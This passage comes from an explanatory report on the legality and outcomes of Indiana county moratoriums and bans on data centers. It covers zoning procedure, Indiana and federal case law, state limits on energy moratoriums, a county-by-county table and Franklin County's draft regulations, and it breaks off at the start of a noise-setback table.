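The case that the 2026 elections contributed to the spread is weaker. Stauffer wanted every candidate to face questions about data centers in the midterms, and in Miami County a farmer filed to run for commissioner because of the issue. Moratoriums also multiplied as the November vote approached, as one would expect if commissioners were worried about their seats. But the number would probably have risen over those months anyway if counties were copying one another. A better test would be whether counties with close commissioner races acted sooner than those where incumbents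 had no serious opponent. Five counties had adopted moratoriums before 2026 began, and in Marion County, the largest to adopt one, no council seat was on the ballot that year.

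## When is a county moratorium or ban lawful in Indiana?

An Indiana county can lawfully pause data centers if it has a comprehensive plan and follows the 600 Series procedure to adopt the pause as a change to its zoning ordinance. Local governments that failed to do this have lost in court over landfills, a quarry and an off-track betting parlor. There seems to be no ruling yet on a county's data center moratorium or ban, so lawyers have to reason from these older cases.

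The rule is strict because counties have no zoning power of their own. As the Fort Wayne lawyer Eherenman explains in *Zoning Moratoria Under Indiana and Federal Law*, every zoning measure, even a temporary one, must rest on a power that the legislature granted expressly or by necessary implication.

### The steps for adopting a moratorium

A county needs a plan commission and a comprehensive plan before it can adopt any zoning, according to *Development Moratoria* (2025), a presentation by Palmer, a planner at Indiana University. The ten counties without planning and zoning therefore can't pass a moratorium quickly, because they would first have to write and adopt a plan.

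In the other counties, a moratorium is an amendment to the text of the zoning ordinance. Either the plan commission or the county commissioners can propose it, and it then goes through the same steps as a rezoning: public notice, a plan commission hearing and recommendation, and a final vote by the commissioners. The deadlines are maximums, so a county could finish in about two weeks if the commissioners meet soon after the plan commission, as they did in DeKalb County.

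Wabash County used this procedure in August 2026. The plan commission's resolution recommending the moratorium accompanies the county's *Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) and would help the county prove in court that it consulted the commission.

The last step depends on the type of plan commission. In a county with an "advisory" commission, the county commissioners can amend a proposal and adopt it as amended. If they reject it, the county can't consider it again for a year, according to the planning statute's text on FindLaw. In a county with an "area" commission, an amended proposal goes back to the plan commission, which has 45 days to respond.

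Marion County has a "metropolitan" commission, and according to Purdue Extension, only the commission can start a change to the zoning text under that system. This is probably why the City-County Council could only ask for a pause in May 2026 and later had to attach the moratorium to rules the commission had already sent it. If the commission had refused the amended version, the council could still have put the moratorium into effect by affirming it within 45 days.

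A small mistake doesn't necessarily invalidate a moratorium, because the law requires only "substantial compliance" with the notice and hearing rules. Skipping the procedure altogether is much more serious.

### How courts came to treat moratoriums as zoning

The oldest of the main cases arose from a rezoning in Madison County. In August 1955 the county's plan commission approved the rezoning of about nine acres for a grocery warehouse, next to a subdivision in Anderson where K.G. Horton & Sons owned 77 lots. The company feared that its lots would lose value and relied on the county's zoning ordinance to challenge the decision.

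The ordinance in *K.G. Horton & Sons, Inc. v. Board of Zoning Appeals* (1956) was an "interim" measure from 1946 that, by its own terms, could not last more than a year. The commissioners kept renewing it and never adopted a master plan. The Supreme Court of Indiana held that they had no power to do this. Horton lost its case because the ordinance was void. Residents who rely on an improperly adopted moratorium could lose for the same reason.

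Horton does not clearly prohibit every extension. Madison County had no master plan, and the court objected to the county using temporary zoning in place of one. Franklin County already had a zoning code when it extended its two-month data center moratorium by a year, and its plan commission had recommended the extension. Franklin County would have a better argument than Madison County, at least while it is still writing permanent rules.

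The next case concerned a landfill in Jay County. A company called Pro-Eco bought an option on a farm in September 1988 and spent $214,349 on planning and testing the site. In March 1989, after learning of the project, the county commissioners prohibited new landfills for up to three years while the county prepared land-use rules. The county had no comprehensive plan.

In *Pro-Eco, Inc. v. Board of Commissioners of Jay County, Indiana* (1992), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Indiana, ruled that Jay County's moratorium was zoning. The county had argued that it wasn't, because it did not divide the county into districts. The court reasoned that the moratorium served one of the purposes of zoning, because it kept existing land uses in place while the county planned for future development. Otherwise, the court said, a county could avoid the planning statute by declaring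 a moratorium whenever it heard of a project it didn't like.

The county also relied on Indiana's Home Rule law, which gives local governments broad powers to protect public health and safety. But that law requires them to follow any specific procedure set by another statute, and the planning statute sets one, so the moratorium was void.

Later in 1992, the same court struck down a Fountain County ordinance that required a county permit for landfills and set siting standards that effectively excluded them, although the ordinance was not called a moratorium. According to ELR's summary of *Triple G Landfills v. Board of Comm'rs of Fountain County* (1992), the company could sue without first applying for a permit because it had already invested in the project. A county that put near-impossible conditions on data centers in a separate licensing law could face a similar suit.

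Neither of those counties had a comprehensive plan, but Indianapolis did when it tried to pause off-track betting parlors in 1994. The City-County Council passed a resolution on May 23 asking city agencies to refuse permits for 90 days. The company Sagamore Park applied for an improvement location permit on July 21, and the city denied it the same day.

In *Sagamore Park v. City of Indianapolis* (1994), the city said that its council's resolution was only a request, which city agencies chose to honor. A federal district court looked at the practical effect and found that the resolution was zoning. Both sides agreed that the city had not followed the zoning procedure, so the moratorium was void.

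The old rules didn't mention betting parlors, so the court then had to decide whether they allowed one. They did allow bingo halls, massage parlors and uses "similar and comparable in character," and the court decided that a betting parlor was similar enough. If a court voided a county's data center moratorium, and the county's ordinance allowed similar uses in industrial districts, the court could likewise decide that data centers were allowed there.

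*Not in My Backyard*, a 1997 *Indiana Law Journal* article by Ailes, an Indiana law student, criticizes these decisions. It argues that a temporary halt preserves existing conditions while a community writes its zoning and is not itself zoning. Local officials can't foresee every use, and under the courts' rule a developer may apply before they have time to act.

This objection is strongest for a county with no comprehensive plan, since preparing one can take a long time, and weaker for a county that has a plan and can adopt a moratorium in two weeks. In any case, Indiana's courts have since accepted the federal courts' view.

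In 2008 the Indiana Supreme Court upheld a Carmel ordinance on blasting, fencing and pollution at mines, even though the city had not used the 600 Series, the state's procedures for adopting zoning ordinances. The court explained that the ordinance regulated how companies mined, while zoning determines which uses a community permits and where. It gave Jay County's landfill moratorium as an example of zoning.

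The Indiana Court of Appeals applied this test in *Rogers Group, Inc. v. Tippecanoe County* (2016). Tippecanoe County had banned new quarries on any site with 100 or more homes within two miles. The county conceded that the ban would be invalid if it was zoning, but argued that its general power to protect the public covered the ban. The court called the ban "quintessential zoning," which made it void. The court left in place a separate requirement to get a special exception before mining in a flood plain.

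A moratorium on data centers clearly controls which uses a county permits, and a minimum distance from homes controls where data centers can go. A county would need to use the 600 Series for both. It might be able to limit noise without the 600 Series, since a noise limit concerns how data centers operate, but most counties would be safer putting all the rules in the zoning ordinance.

### Why a void moratorium rarely leads to damages

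After winning its first case, Pro-Eco sought compensation and lost on every claim in *Pro-Eco, Inc. v. Board of Commissioners of Jay County, Indiana* (1995). The Seventh Circuit first considered the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property. State law determines what counts as property, and Indiana, unlike California, does not treat an option as an interest in the land. Pro-Eco had only an option on the farm when the county acted, so this claim failed.

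Pro-Eco bought the farm two months after the county adopted the moratorium. The court also refused compensation for the period after the purchase, because the company had known about the restriction and could have paid less for the land.

Pro-Eco's due process claim failed partly because the moratorium applied to everyone and a company representative had attended the hearing on it. The county had not followed the state's zoning procedure, but that alone did not violate the U.S. Constitution. The commissioners probably had Pro-Eco in mind, but they could pass a general law in response to one company's plans if the law was a rational way to protect the public. Indiana law also made the county immune from ordinary damages suits over adopting an ordinance.

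This decision should worry data center developers, who often hold options while they seek zoning approval. A farmer who owns the land does have a property interest, but would still need to prove that the moratorium amounted to a taking.

The court also stated that counties can adopt moratoriums if they follow the proper procedure. Eherenman describes invalidation as the typical remedy in Indiana, with damages only for a constitutional violation. A county that makes a mistake therefore risks losing control over the project more than it risks owing large damages. Invalidation can still be very valuable to a developer, since a court may order the county to judge the developer's application under the old rules.

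### Which projects can escape a valid moratorium

A developer who files early enough can keep the old rules even if the county adopts new ones lawfully. Under section 1109 of the planning statute, as published by FindLaw, a complete permit application freezes the local rules for that project, including related permits from the same local authority, for at least three years. The freeze applies even if the county or the General Assembly changes the rules while the application is pending.

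Suppose a company owned industrial land in DeKalb County that was zoned to allow data centers. The county adopted its moratorium on April 13, 2026. If the company filed a complete application on April 10, the rules in force that day would govern the project until at least April 10, 2029. If it filed on April 14, the moratorium would apply. If the company that filed on April 10 got its permit and began work on June 1, 2027, it would lose the protection of the earlier rules if it had not finished by June 1, 2037.

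The freeze preserves the old rules but doesn't guarantee approval. If those rules prohibit data centers on farmland, filing early won't help. The permits in section 1109 include improvement location permits, variances, special exceptions and site-specific development plans. They don't include ordinary rezonings, so a petition to rezone a farm probably wouldn't freeze the rules.

A developer can also gain a vested right by obtaining a permit or by reasonably relying on existing law for a specific project. The law is less clear on how much a company must spend or do before its reliance counts. Rogers Group claimed a vested right after leasing mineral rights and investing in its quarry. The trial court rejected the claim, and the Court of Appeals didn't need to decide it because it had already voided the ban.

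### The one-year limit on moratoriums for power plants

The legislature revised section 1109 in Senate Enrolled Act 425, which became law on May 6, 2025, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2025). The same act added section 1109.5, which since July 1, 2025, has limited local moratoriums on electricity generation projects to one year. A local government can't extend or renew the moratorium, according to the official heading reproduced in Wells County's *Indiana Code Prohibition Against Banning Energy Generation Projects* (2025).

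FindLaw's *Indiana Code Title 36. Local Government § 36-7-4-1109.5* exempts projects by public utilities, their affiliates and electric cooperatives, and does not mention data centers. A data center uses electricity, so a moratorium on data centers alone is outside the section's time limit. Indiana has no general limit on how long other moratoriums may last.

Eherenman reports that the sponsors wanted to stop local governments from repeating "temporary" moratoriums to keep out energy projects permanently. Eherenman also lists battery storage among the projects covered, which is debatable because the statute refers to equipment "used in the generation of electricity," and a battery stores electricity rather than generating it.

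The limit could matter if a data center has its own power plant. After a year, the developer could argue that the county can no longer prohibit the plant, even if the data center is still on hold. But a company that wanted the plant only to supply its servers would gain little from winning.

SEA 425 also created "energy production zones" on certain land that had a closed mine or a power plant of at least 80 megawatts at the start of 2025. Palmer explains that an owner can build a power plant there without a local permit if the state's utility regulator has approved it or declined to review it. Sites that already had commercial solar or connected wind power don't qualify. The exemption covers the power plant, so a data center on the same land would presumably still need the county's approval. A failed 2026 bill, HB 1333, would have overridden local rules for data centers on some farmland,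 according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's update *Developer Developments* (2026).

### Why Owen County's moratorium covers rezoning

A data center developer usually needs several approvals. Wabash County's plan commission, for example, recommended a moratorium on one of them, the improvement location permit. If a moratorium covers only that permit, a landowner can still ask to rezone a farm during the pause. Owen County's rule bars rezoning land for a future data center.

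If the owner succeeds after three months and the county's industrial district allows data centers, the developer can file a complete permit application the day after the moratorium ends. If the county hasn't finished its new rules by then, section 1109 keeps the old ones in effect for that project for at least three years. The county would have spent a year preparing for data centers but couldn't apply the results to this one.

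County commissioners could prevent this by voting against the rezoning, but a rezoning recommended by the plan commission would take effect if the commissioners missed the deadline to vote. Owen County's wording guards against that and lets officials give a simple answer when a landowner asks.

A moratorium on rezoning petitions for data centers might still be hard to enforce. An owner could request industrial zoning for a warehouse, or without naming a use, and consider a data center later. An owner might also argue that the county can vote against a rezoning petition but can't refuse to hear it, since the planning statute requires a hearing. Permanent rules for the industrial district would avoid both problems, because the owner's intent at the time of the rezoning would no longer matter.

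### How the Constitution limits a pause

A county can follow the zoning statute and still violate the U.S. Constitution. The main Supreme Court decision on moratoriums is *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), which Eherenman summarizes. A regional agency had stopped development around Lake Tahoe for a total of 32 months while it prepared a land-use plan. Landowners argued that losing all economic use of their land, even temporarily, was automatically a taking.

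The court disagreed. It considered the property as a whole, including its future use, and noted that land tends to regain its value when a temporary restriction ends. If governments had to pay for every pause, officials might rush their planning or skip it.

Courts instead apply the test from *Penn Central* (1978), which has three main factors: the economic effect on the owner, the owner's investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. The court in *Tahoe-Sierra* also suggested "special skepticism" toward moratoriums longer than a year, but it did not set a fixed limit.

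Most data center moratoriums look fairly safe under this test. An owner can still farm the land or use it for anything else the zoning permits, whereas the owners at Lake Tahoe said they had lost all economic use of their land. The owner could still lose a lot of money if a developer was offering far more than a farmer would pay. In the Texas case described below, a developer had agreed to pay an average of about $100,000 an acre.

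The owner's expectations would probably matter a lot. Someone who bought industrial land because the zoning allowed data centers would have a better case than a farmer who hoped to sell but needed a rezoning that the county was free to refuse.

Due process and equal protection are easier for the county to satisfy. In most zoning cases, the county needs only a rational connection between the restriction and a legitimate public goal. In the 1995 Pro-Eco case, the Seventh Circuit held that a court can accept any sound reason it can imagine, without proof from the government. Concern about water, noise or the power supply would probably be enough.

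Indiana's constitution has a separate equal privileges clause, which requires unequal treatment to relate to real differences between the groups and to apply uniformly within each. A developer might ask why the county paused data centers but not factories that use as much power. The county would have to explain how the two differ, perhaps by pointing to long-standing rules for factories in its code.

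### Can a county ban data centers permanently?

Lawyers disagree about whether bans are lawful. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), a national article for developers and local governments, argues that a permanent ban would "almost certainly be doomed to failure" because it excludes a lawful use of land. Parke County's attorney gave the commissioners similar advice. But the article cites no Indiana case and notes that the law varies from state to state.

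Counties that have banned data centers have a strong defense against one type of takings claim. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the government must pay if a regulation permanently removes all beneficial use of a property. Owners can still farm their land or use it in other ways under a ban, so *Lucas* would rarely apply. An owner could still bring a claim under the *Penn Central* test, but would have to show more than the loss of a profitable sale.

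The argument that a county can't completely exclude a lawful use is harder to assess. The Indiana moratorium and quarry cases above were decided on procedure, and none held that a county must allow every lawful business somewhere. In the first Pro-Eco decision, the Seventh Circuit remarked that a countywide ban on landfills, airports or factories, adopted after a master plan, would certainly be a zoning ordinance, but it didn't consider whether such a ban would be valid.

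The 1995 decision also helps the counties, because the court found it rational to prohibit landfills throughout Jay County. A developer would point out that the prohibition was temporary and that landfills pose different risks than data centers. Both sides can also cite the planning statute, whose purposes include protecting healthy surroundings for families and recognizing the needs of industry and business as communities grow.

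Even under a ban, an owner could ask for a use variance if the board of zoning appeals can grant one. The request would probably fail on good farmland, but the option would help the county argue that approval was still possible.

Counties would be wise to adopt a ban openly through the 600 Series instead of renewing a moratorium indefinitely. Eherenman warns that a court may treat a pause with no real deadline or planning as a disguised ban. In the California case *Monks v. City of Rancho Palos Verdes* (2008), the court held that a building freeze that had lasted about 30 years in a landslide area was a taking.

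### Three moratoriums that raise legal questions

Huntington County adopted its moratorium as a zoning text amendment, Ordinance 2026-04, which is the right kind of law. The moratorium has no end date and lasts until the county has had time to write new rules. That may not be a problem by itself, because Palmer lists a future event, such as another zoning amendment, as one way to set the end of a moratorium.

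The county's position would weaken if the work stopped. Once the moratorium turns a year old on February 23, 2027, a court might ask for evidence of meetings, research and drafts. The moratorium also covers battery storage. If storage counts as electricity generation, that part can't last beyond the first year, whatever progress the county has made.

Moratorium Nation reports that Shelby County adopted its moratorium by resolution. According to The Legal 500, many courts don't allow a resolution to suspend an ordinance, because an ordinance is a higher form of law. The 1994 Indianapolis case is the closest precedent, because it also involved a short moratorium in a place that already had zoning.

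Calling the document a resolution does not by itself make a moratorium void, however. Indianapolis lost because it had not followed the zoning procedure. If Shelby County gave notice, held a plan commission hearing and received a recommendation before the vote, it could argue that its resolution was in effect a zoning amendment. If it did not take those steps, the moratorium was probably void from the start.

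A developer whose application the county refused during a moratorium might still have a claim after the moratorium expires. In Indianapolis, the court ruled after the original 90 days had passed and still applied the old rules to Sagamore Park's application. Shelby County has been more careful with its permanent rules. An August 2026 agenda lists a proposed data center overlay district as an amendment to the zoning text (Shelby County Plan Commission, 2026).

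Section 1109.5 applies to part of Putnam County's moratorium because the moratorium also halts energy projects. It was due to end on November 17, 2026, exactly one year after the county adopted it, which is within the limit. The county could try to extend the data center part through the 600 Series, but section 1109.5 would bar it from extending the halt on private energy projects.

If the county extended all the restrictions together, a court might strike down the energy part and keep the rest. That would be more likely if the ordinance had a clause like Wabash County's, which keeps the remaining provisions in force if one is invalid. It is unclear who would sue, since EnergyRe, the company in the original solar dispute, has withdrawn its application to rezone land for a 150-megawatt project.

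### Developers' lawsuits in other states

Developers have started to challenge data center moratoriums outside Indiana. In Ohio, Thor Equities sued the city of Urbana in federal court on June 19, 2026. WYSO's *Urbana backed down from rules paving way for big data centers* (2026) reported that the city had allowed data centers in its manufacturing district in April 2025 and later approved a tax abatement for Thor's 460,000-square-foot project. Thor submitted a site plan in February 2026, and a city board rejected it. The council passed a one-year moratorium in March and removed data centers from the permitted uses in June. Thor says that it spent more than $19 million and that the city should have applied the rules in force when Thor filed its plan.

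A Texas developer, RCM Hill, sued Hill County on May 27, 2026, two weeks after the county's governing body voted 3–2 to adopt a moratorium. The company wants the court to void the moratorium and estimates its damages at more than $100 million, according to the television station KXXV. In its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), the company says it spent nearly $1 million on contractual rights to buy more than 800 acres for a 1,235-megawatt data center. If those rights were options and the case were in Indiana, the Pro-Eco decision would be a serious obstacle to the company's takings claim. Texas law may treat options differently.

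A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to a data center moratorium, partly because the company had been inconsistent about what property interest it held, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The judge dismissed the case without prejudice, so the company may be able to file again.

A Kentucky suit is closer to the Indiana cases on procedure. WNKY's *Lawsuit reveals Cave City Data Center proposal* reports that Kentucky Industrial Alliance accuses Cave City of adopting its one-year moratorium without planning commission review or the required notice and hearing. The company also says it filed its development plan before the city adopted the moratorium. An Indiana developer could make both arguments under the 600 Series and section 1109.

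No developer appears to have sued an Indiana county over a data center moratorium. A developer may not think a lawsuit is worthwhile if the moratorium will end in a few months, damages are unlikely, and the developer will need the same officials' approval afterward. It might also find another site sooner than it could get a ruling.

Residents have brought the known Indiana cases, including the Decatur Township suit over Sabey's variance (covered by Indiana Public Media) and a challenge to the town of Pittsboro's rezoning for the developer Vantage (*Pittsboro residents ask court to halt planned Hendricks County data center*, The Indiana Lawyer). On April 14, 2026, Fulton County resident Richard O'Neill sued the plan commission and the committee reviewing its data center ordinance. He accuses the committee of violating Indiana's Open Door Law, which governs public meetings (*Lawsuit launched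 against Fulton County Area Plan Commission*, GIANT fm). Counties therefore also have to follow proper procedure while they write the permanent rules, and the first challenge may come from a resident instead of a developer.

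## What replaces a moratorium when it ends?

A county can replace its moratorium with a ban on data centers or an ordinance that regulates them. If neither is ready by the end date, it must extend the moratorium or let it lapse. Of the 11 counties that had adopted moratoriums by mid-April 2026, Marshall and Starke have since banned data centers, White and DeKalb have adopted permanent rules, and Franklin has extended its moratorium by a year. In the other six, the moratorium was still running in early December or its outcome was unclear. The table also includes five moratoriums adopted later.

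| County | Start | End date | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall | Feb. 3, 2025 | Feb. 2027 | Ban, Apr. 20, 2026 |
| White | Oct. 20, 2025 | Apr. 20, 2026 | Regulating ordinance, by Feb. 2026 |
| Putnam | Nov. 17, 2025 | Nov. 17, 2026 | Unclear |
| Starke | Dec. 15, 2025 | Dec. 2026 | Ban, Oct. 19, 2026 |
| Franklin | Dec. 24, 2025 | Feb. 24, 2027, after extension | Ordinance in draft |
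| Pulaski | Feb. 2, 2026 | Feb. 2027 | Still running |
| Huntington | Feb. 23, 2026 | No fixed end | Still running |
| Shelby | Feb. 23, 2026 | Aug. 2026 | Vote on ordinance due Aug. 17; outcome unclear |
| Dearborn | Feb. 25, 2026 | Feb. 2027 | Plan commission recommends another year |
| Fulton | Mar. 2, 2026 | Mar. 2027 | Still running |
| DeKalb | Apr. 13, 2026 | Oct. 2026 | Lapsed, then regulating ordinance in Nov. |
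| Boone | June 16, 2026 | June 15, 2027 | Still running |
| Marion | Aug. 19, 2026 | Dec. 31, 2027 | Still running |
| Steuben | Sept. 15, 2026 | Mar. 2027 | Still running |
| Decatur | Sept. 21, 2026 | Dec. 31, 2026 | Still running |
| Owen | Sept. 22, 2026 | Sept. 2027 | Ordinance in draft |

The Pulaski County commissioners voted on February 2, according to the Pulaski County Journal's *12 month data center moratorium passes unanimously*. This resolves the conflicting dates in Moratorium Nation.

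### When the end date comes before the new rules

Putnam County's moratorium was due to end on November 17, 2026. The commissioners had adopted it by a 2–1 vote a year earlier, according to Giant FM's *Putnam County Commissioners vote in favor of moratorium on solar farms*. There was no public sign of an extension or a replacement by early December. If the county adopted neither, its older zoning rules apply again.

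The main risk of a lapse is that a developer will file under the old rules before the new ones are ready. DeKalb County ran that risk because its six-month moratorium expired around October 13 and the commissioners did not adopt their ordinance until November. The gap seems to have done no harm, since Commissioner Kellen Dooley said no data center company had approached the county, according to the Fort Wayne radio station WOWO.

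Six more of the moratoriums in the table end between December 31 and mid-March. Decatur County's ends first, followed by those in Pulaski, Franklin, Dearborn, Fulton and Steuben counties. *Commissioners Approve Short-Term Data Center Moratorium* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that the Decatur County commissioners could extend theirs if the county and the city of Greensburg had not finished their comprehensive plan. Boone County's moratorium lasts until June 15, 2027, according to WRTV's *Boone County approves moratorium on new data centers*, and Marion County's lasts until the end of that year, according to *New data centers temporarily banned in Marion County* (Cassel, 2026).

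Six months can be enough to write new rules. White County added a data center section to its zoning code within four months of adopting its moratorium. But Franklin County first gave itself two months and then needed another year. Pulaski County's commissioners initially suggested six months, but the plan commission chose 12, partly because it had so much other work. Its members also wanted time to tour a data center, as they had done with battery storage.

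Dearborn County may need two years to replace its moratorium with rules for data centers. The moratorium stopped the county from processing rezoning applications for commercial solar, battery storage and data centers, according to WVXU's *Dearborn County commissioners approve moratorium on solar farms, data center projects* (2026). In November the plan commission advanced rules for large solar farms but recommended halting data centers for another year, WCPO's *Dearborn Co. Planning Commission advances proposed rules for large-scale solar farms* reported. The commission may have acted on solar first because the state limits moratoriums on power projects to one year.

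Some residents would rather extend a moratorium than replace it with an ordinance. In Warrick County, in southwestern Indiana, the plan commission voted 5–2 in early November to send the commissioners a data center ordinance with an unfavorable recommendation. The commissioners tabled it on November 9, after some residents had asked for another six-month moratorium, according to *Warrick County Vote On Proposed Data Center Ordinance* (Santini, 2026). At the same meeting, the commissioners discussed the possible annexation of land in Boonville for a data center. Neither a county ordinance nor another moratorium would normally apply to annexed land.

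Therese Dorau of ERI told Indiana Public Media that a responsible moratorium gives a government a set time for research. By that standard, Franklin County can justify its extension fairly easily because it has published six drafts of its rules, whereas a county extending a moratorium with no drafts would have a harder time.

### What the four bans prohibit

Marshall County's commissioners approved their ban more than nine months before their moratorium was due to end. WOWO's *Marshall County Could Set Precedent with Data Center Ban* lists land use, infrastructure demands and possible safety risks as the reasons. The commissioners also required battery storage to be a quarter mile from any adjoining property line, and they advanced a five-acre limit on solar projects. Residents had raised safety concerns after a storm damaged a solar site in the region. The storm damage helps explain the solar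 and battery rules but is weak evidence for banning data centers.

Starke County's ban covers commercial data centers in every zoning district on unincorporated land. The county cited extreme water consumption, strain on the electrical grid and low-frequency noise, according to WVPE's *Starke County approves data center ban*. The county's moratorium had applied only to data centers of 5,000 square feet or more, but the ban appears to have no minimum size. The word "commercial" might still exempt a school or hospital that runs servers for its own use.

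In March 2026, before Starke County was set on a ban, its plan commission circulated draft findings for the "regulation/restriction" of commercial data centers, according to Moratorium Nation. By October, planning director John McCurrie was telling the commissioners that public opposition was "pretty unanimous." He was describing people who spoke at public meetings, which residents who might accept a data center have less reason to attend.

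WBAA reported in July that Cass and Marshall were the only counties with bans, and Indiana Public Media added Monroe County in August. Neither outlet described the terms of the Cass and Monroe bans or the reasons for them. A data center inside Bloomington, in Monroe County, would normally be subject to the city's rules instead of the county's.

Starke County's ban makes four, the same number that ERI reported in October. ERI's count probably included it, unless another county has a ban that the news reports did not name.

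### St. Joseph County's proposed ban

The St. Joseph County Council, which votes on zoning, voted 6–3 on September 22, 2026 to have the plan commission develop a ban on new hyperscale data centers, according to ABC57's *Economic impact shapes opposition to St. Joseph County data center ban*. The ban would apply to unincorporated land. The county has already approved data centers for Amazon and Microsoft, so the ban would affect only later projects.

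The draft defined a hyperscale data center as one of more than 1 million square feet. That threshold is 20 times the Indiana Finance Authority's minimum and 200 times the threshold in Starke County's moratorium. A company could still build a data center of 900,000 square feet. If the threshold applied to each building rather than the whole campus, the company could build several side by side.

On November 17 the plan commission voted 7–0 to send the proposal back with an unfavorable recommendation. WVPE's *Planners say data center ban too vague, hurts growth* reported that some members wanted a better definition, while others thought a ban would be bad for the county's economy. The commission's president, home builder Adam DeVon, was in the second group and suggested that a task force rework the definition before the council proceeded. Jan Cervelli, a newly elected council member who supports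 a ban, also wanted changes, saying it needed scientific research behind it to last. The unanimous vote therefore makes opposition to a ban look stronger than it was.

The council can still adopt a ban. Its land use committee was due to start work on the wording on December 8, and Council President Bryan Tanner expected the bill to stay in committee for some time. But the proposal will fail if the council does not act within the usual 90 days, which expire around the end of February 2027.

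### Which regulating ordinances are final?

Lake, LaPorte, White and DeKalb counties have all adopted their rules. Elkhart County's had only reached the plan commission stage by mid-November.

Lake County's ordinance covers noise, setbacks (minimum distances from property lines or neighboring uses), electricity supply, energy efficiency, water and decommissioning (dismantling the site when it closes). Developers must also submit plans for water use and for the project's future effects on the community.

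LaPorte County, also in the northwest, adopted its ordinance in May 2026. It allows data centers only in industrial zones and only with approval from the board of zoning appeals, according to Gallenberger's *LaPorte County Commissioners approve data center regulations with more expected*. The ordinance also sets setback and noise rules and requires training for local fire departments. Commissioner Steve Holifield called it a "living document," and the county's data center committee planned to meet the following week to discuss changes.

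Holifield believed it was only the second standalone data center ordinance in the state. ERI counted 11 ordinances about two months later. Other counties may have passed ordinances in between, but ERI may also have counted data center rules inside general zoning codes. White County's rules, for example, are in Section 3.20 of its zoning code, which covers applications, water, noise, setbacks, screening and emergency response.

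DeKalb County limits a data center site to 645 acres, slightly more than a square mile. Dooley said the commissioners wanted to steer smaller facilities toward industrial areas and avoid hyperscale development. The acreage limit won't do much to achieve that, because Google's 391-acre site in Monrovia and Decennial Group's 300-acre site in Fulton County would both fit within it. The ordinance's other provisions, on noise, air emissions, zoning, and diesel and gas generators, will probably matter more. Data centers that use municipal water will also have to meet public information requirements.

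Elkhart County's proposal applies to data centers with buildings of at least 50,000 square feet. Those next to homes or schools would have to be at least 250 feet from the property line. Noise could not exceed 60 decibels from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. or 45 decibels at night, and vibrations could not be detectable off the site. WVPE's *St. Joseph, Elkhart counties handling data centers differently* said the plan commission voted unanimously to "adopt" these standards, but a plan commission can only recommend changes to zoning law. There was no confirmation by early December that the county commissioners had approved them.

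### What Franklin County would ask of a developer

Franklin County's 2011 zoning code groups "data processing" with engineering firms and does not define data centers, according to WRBI's *Data Centers On-Hold in Franklin Co*. The proposed replacement, the Franklin County Area Plan Commission's *Data Center Regulations* (2026), went through six public versions between February 17 and August 28, 2026. The August version, still a draft, is about 40 pages long, including definitions.

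The draft allows data centers only as a conditional use in one industrial district, so a company would first need land there. It would pay into an escrow account that the county would use to hire independent experts to check the company's work. It would also need statements from the water and electric utilities that they could serve the site.

Next, the company would submit a preliminary plan with studies of traffic, emergency services, housing, heat, radio interference and the shadows its buildings would cast on neighboring crops. For the noise study, engineers would record existing sound levels for at least seven days. They would then model the data center's noise up to a mile away, assuming the worst weather and the heaviest cooling load. The plan commission would have to approve this plan before the company could submit a final one, which would go through another expert review and another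 vote.

After construction, the county could issue a temporary 180-day certificate so that the company could run the data center at full load. An acoustical engineer from a firm other than the one that did the modeling would then measure the noise. If the data center failed to meet the standards and the county withheld the final certificate, the company would have to shut down the whole data center until it fixed the problem.

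The draft's water rules are especially strict. The data center would have to use a public water utility and could not use groundwater systems or open evaporative cooling towers. Its water use could not exceed 0.05 liters per kilowatt-hour consumed by the computing equipment. For equipment drawing a steady 100 megawatts, the limit would be about 32,000 gallons a day, or 11.6 million gallons a year. ERI estimates that a hyperscale campus, which can be ten times that size, could use millions of gallons a day for cooling.

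A data center on grid power would also have to limit its total electricity use to 1.4 times what its computing equipment uses. Most of the electricity not used by that equipment goes to cooling and to losses in the power system.

Backup generators could run for routine tests only from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, except federal holidays, and the operator would have to log every use. The draft is less clear about noise during power failures. One section calls for "commercially reasonable measures" to reduce generator noise in an emergency, while another requires the generators to meet the usual noise limits. A company designing generator enclosures would need to know which applies, because the second could cost much more to meet.

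An engineer would estimate the cost of removing the buildings, foundations and equipment and restoring the land when the site closed. Before construction began, the company would provide a bond or letter of credit large enough to pay someone else to do the work if it defaulted. An independent professional would review the amount at least every five years. A separate provision requires security worth 125% of the estimated cost of completing infrastructure and restoring the site.

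The definitions at the end of the draft describe financial assurance as cash held by the county, but other provisions allow bonds and letters of credit. The county would need to fix this conflict, since tying up $25 million in cash would normally cost a company far more than buying a bond.

#### How the rules changed between drafts

The Franklin County Area Plan Commission's first draft was stricter than the August version. It limited building height to 60 feet, compared with 75 feet in August, and required noisy equipment to be at least 500 feet from any property line unless an acoustic study justified a shorter distance. It also barred data centers from raising the average temperature at the property line by more than 5°F over 24 hours. By August the county had dropped the 500-foot rule and replaced the temperature limit with a study and a duty to take reasonable measures.

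The first draft also required every developer to sign a community benefit agreement that included annual payments to the county. The August draft makes these agreements voluntary and bars the county from requiring one for approval. A developer would find it harder to attack this version as a demand for money unrelated to the project's effects.

Some changes protect neighbors better. The February draft made developers liable for damage to nearby wells, while the August draft prohibits them from using groundwater systems. The county also lengthened the noise survey from 48 hours to seven days and added a limit on ground vibration. Many of the other changes appear to make the rules easier to apply and defend, but also to give companies more grounds to dispute them. Under the August draft, for example, the county would have to verify that a noise came mainly from the data center before issuing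 a violation.

### Why a noise limit can matter more than a setback

Elkhart County's proposal has both a 250-foot setback and a nighttime noise limit of 45 decibels. The noise limit could keep loud equipment much farther from the property line than the setback would.

Suppose a cooling unit produces 75 decibels at a distance of 50 feet. Sound from a single small source spreads out as it travels, so in open air its level falls by 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. The level would be 69 decibels at 100 feet, 63 at 200 feet and 57 at 400 feet. For any distance *d* in feet, the level is 75 − 20 × log₁₀(*d*/50).

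At 250 feet the level is about 61 decibels, just above Elkhart County's daytime limit. It falls to the nighttime limit of 45 only at about 1,580 feet, more than six times the setback. The same calculation gives these results for the drafts in Franklin and Shelby counties:

| Proposed rules | Setback from property line | Sound level at that distance | Night limit | Distance needed at night |
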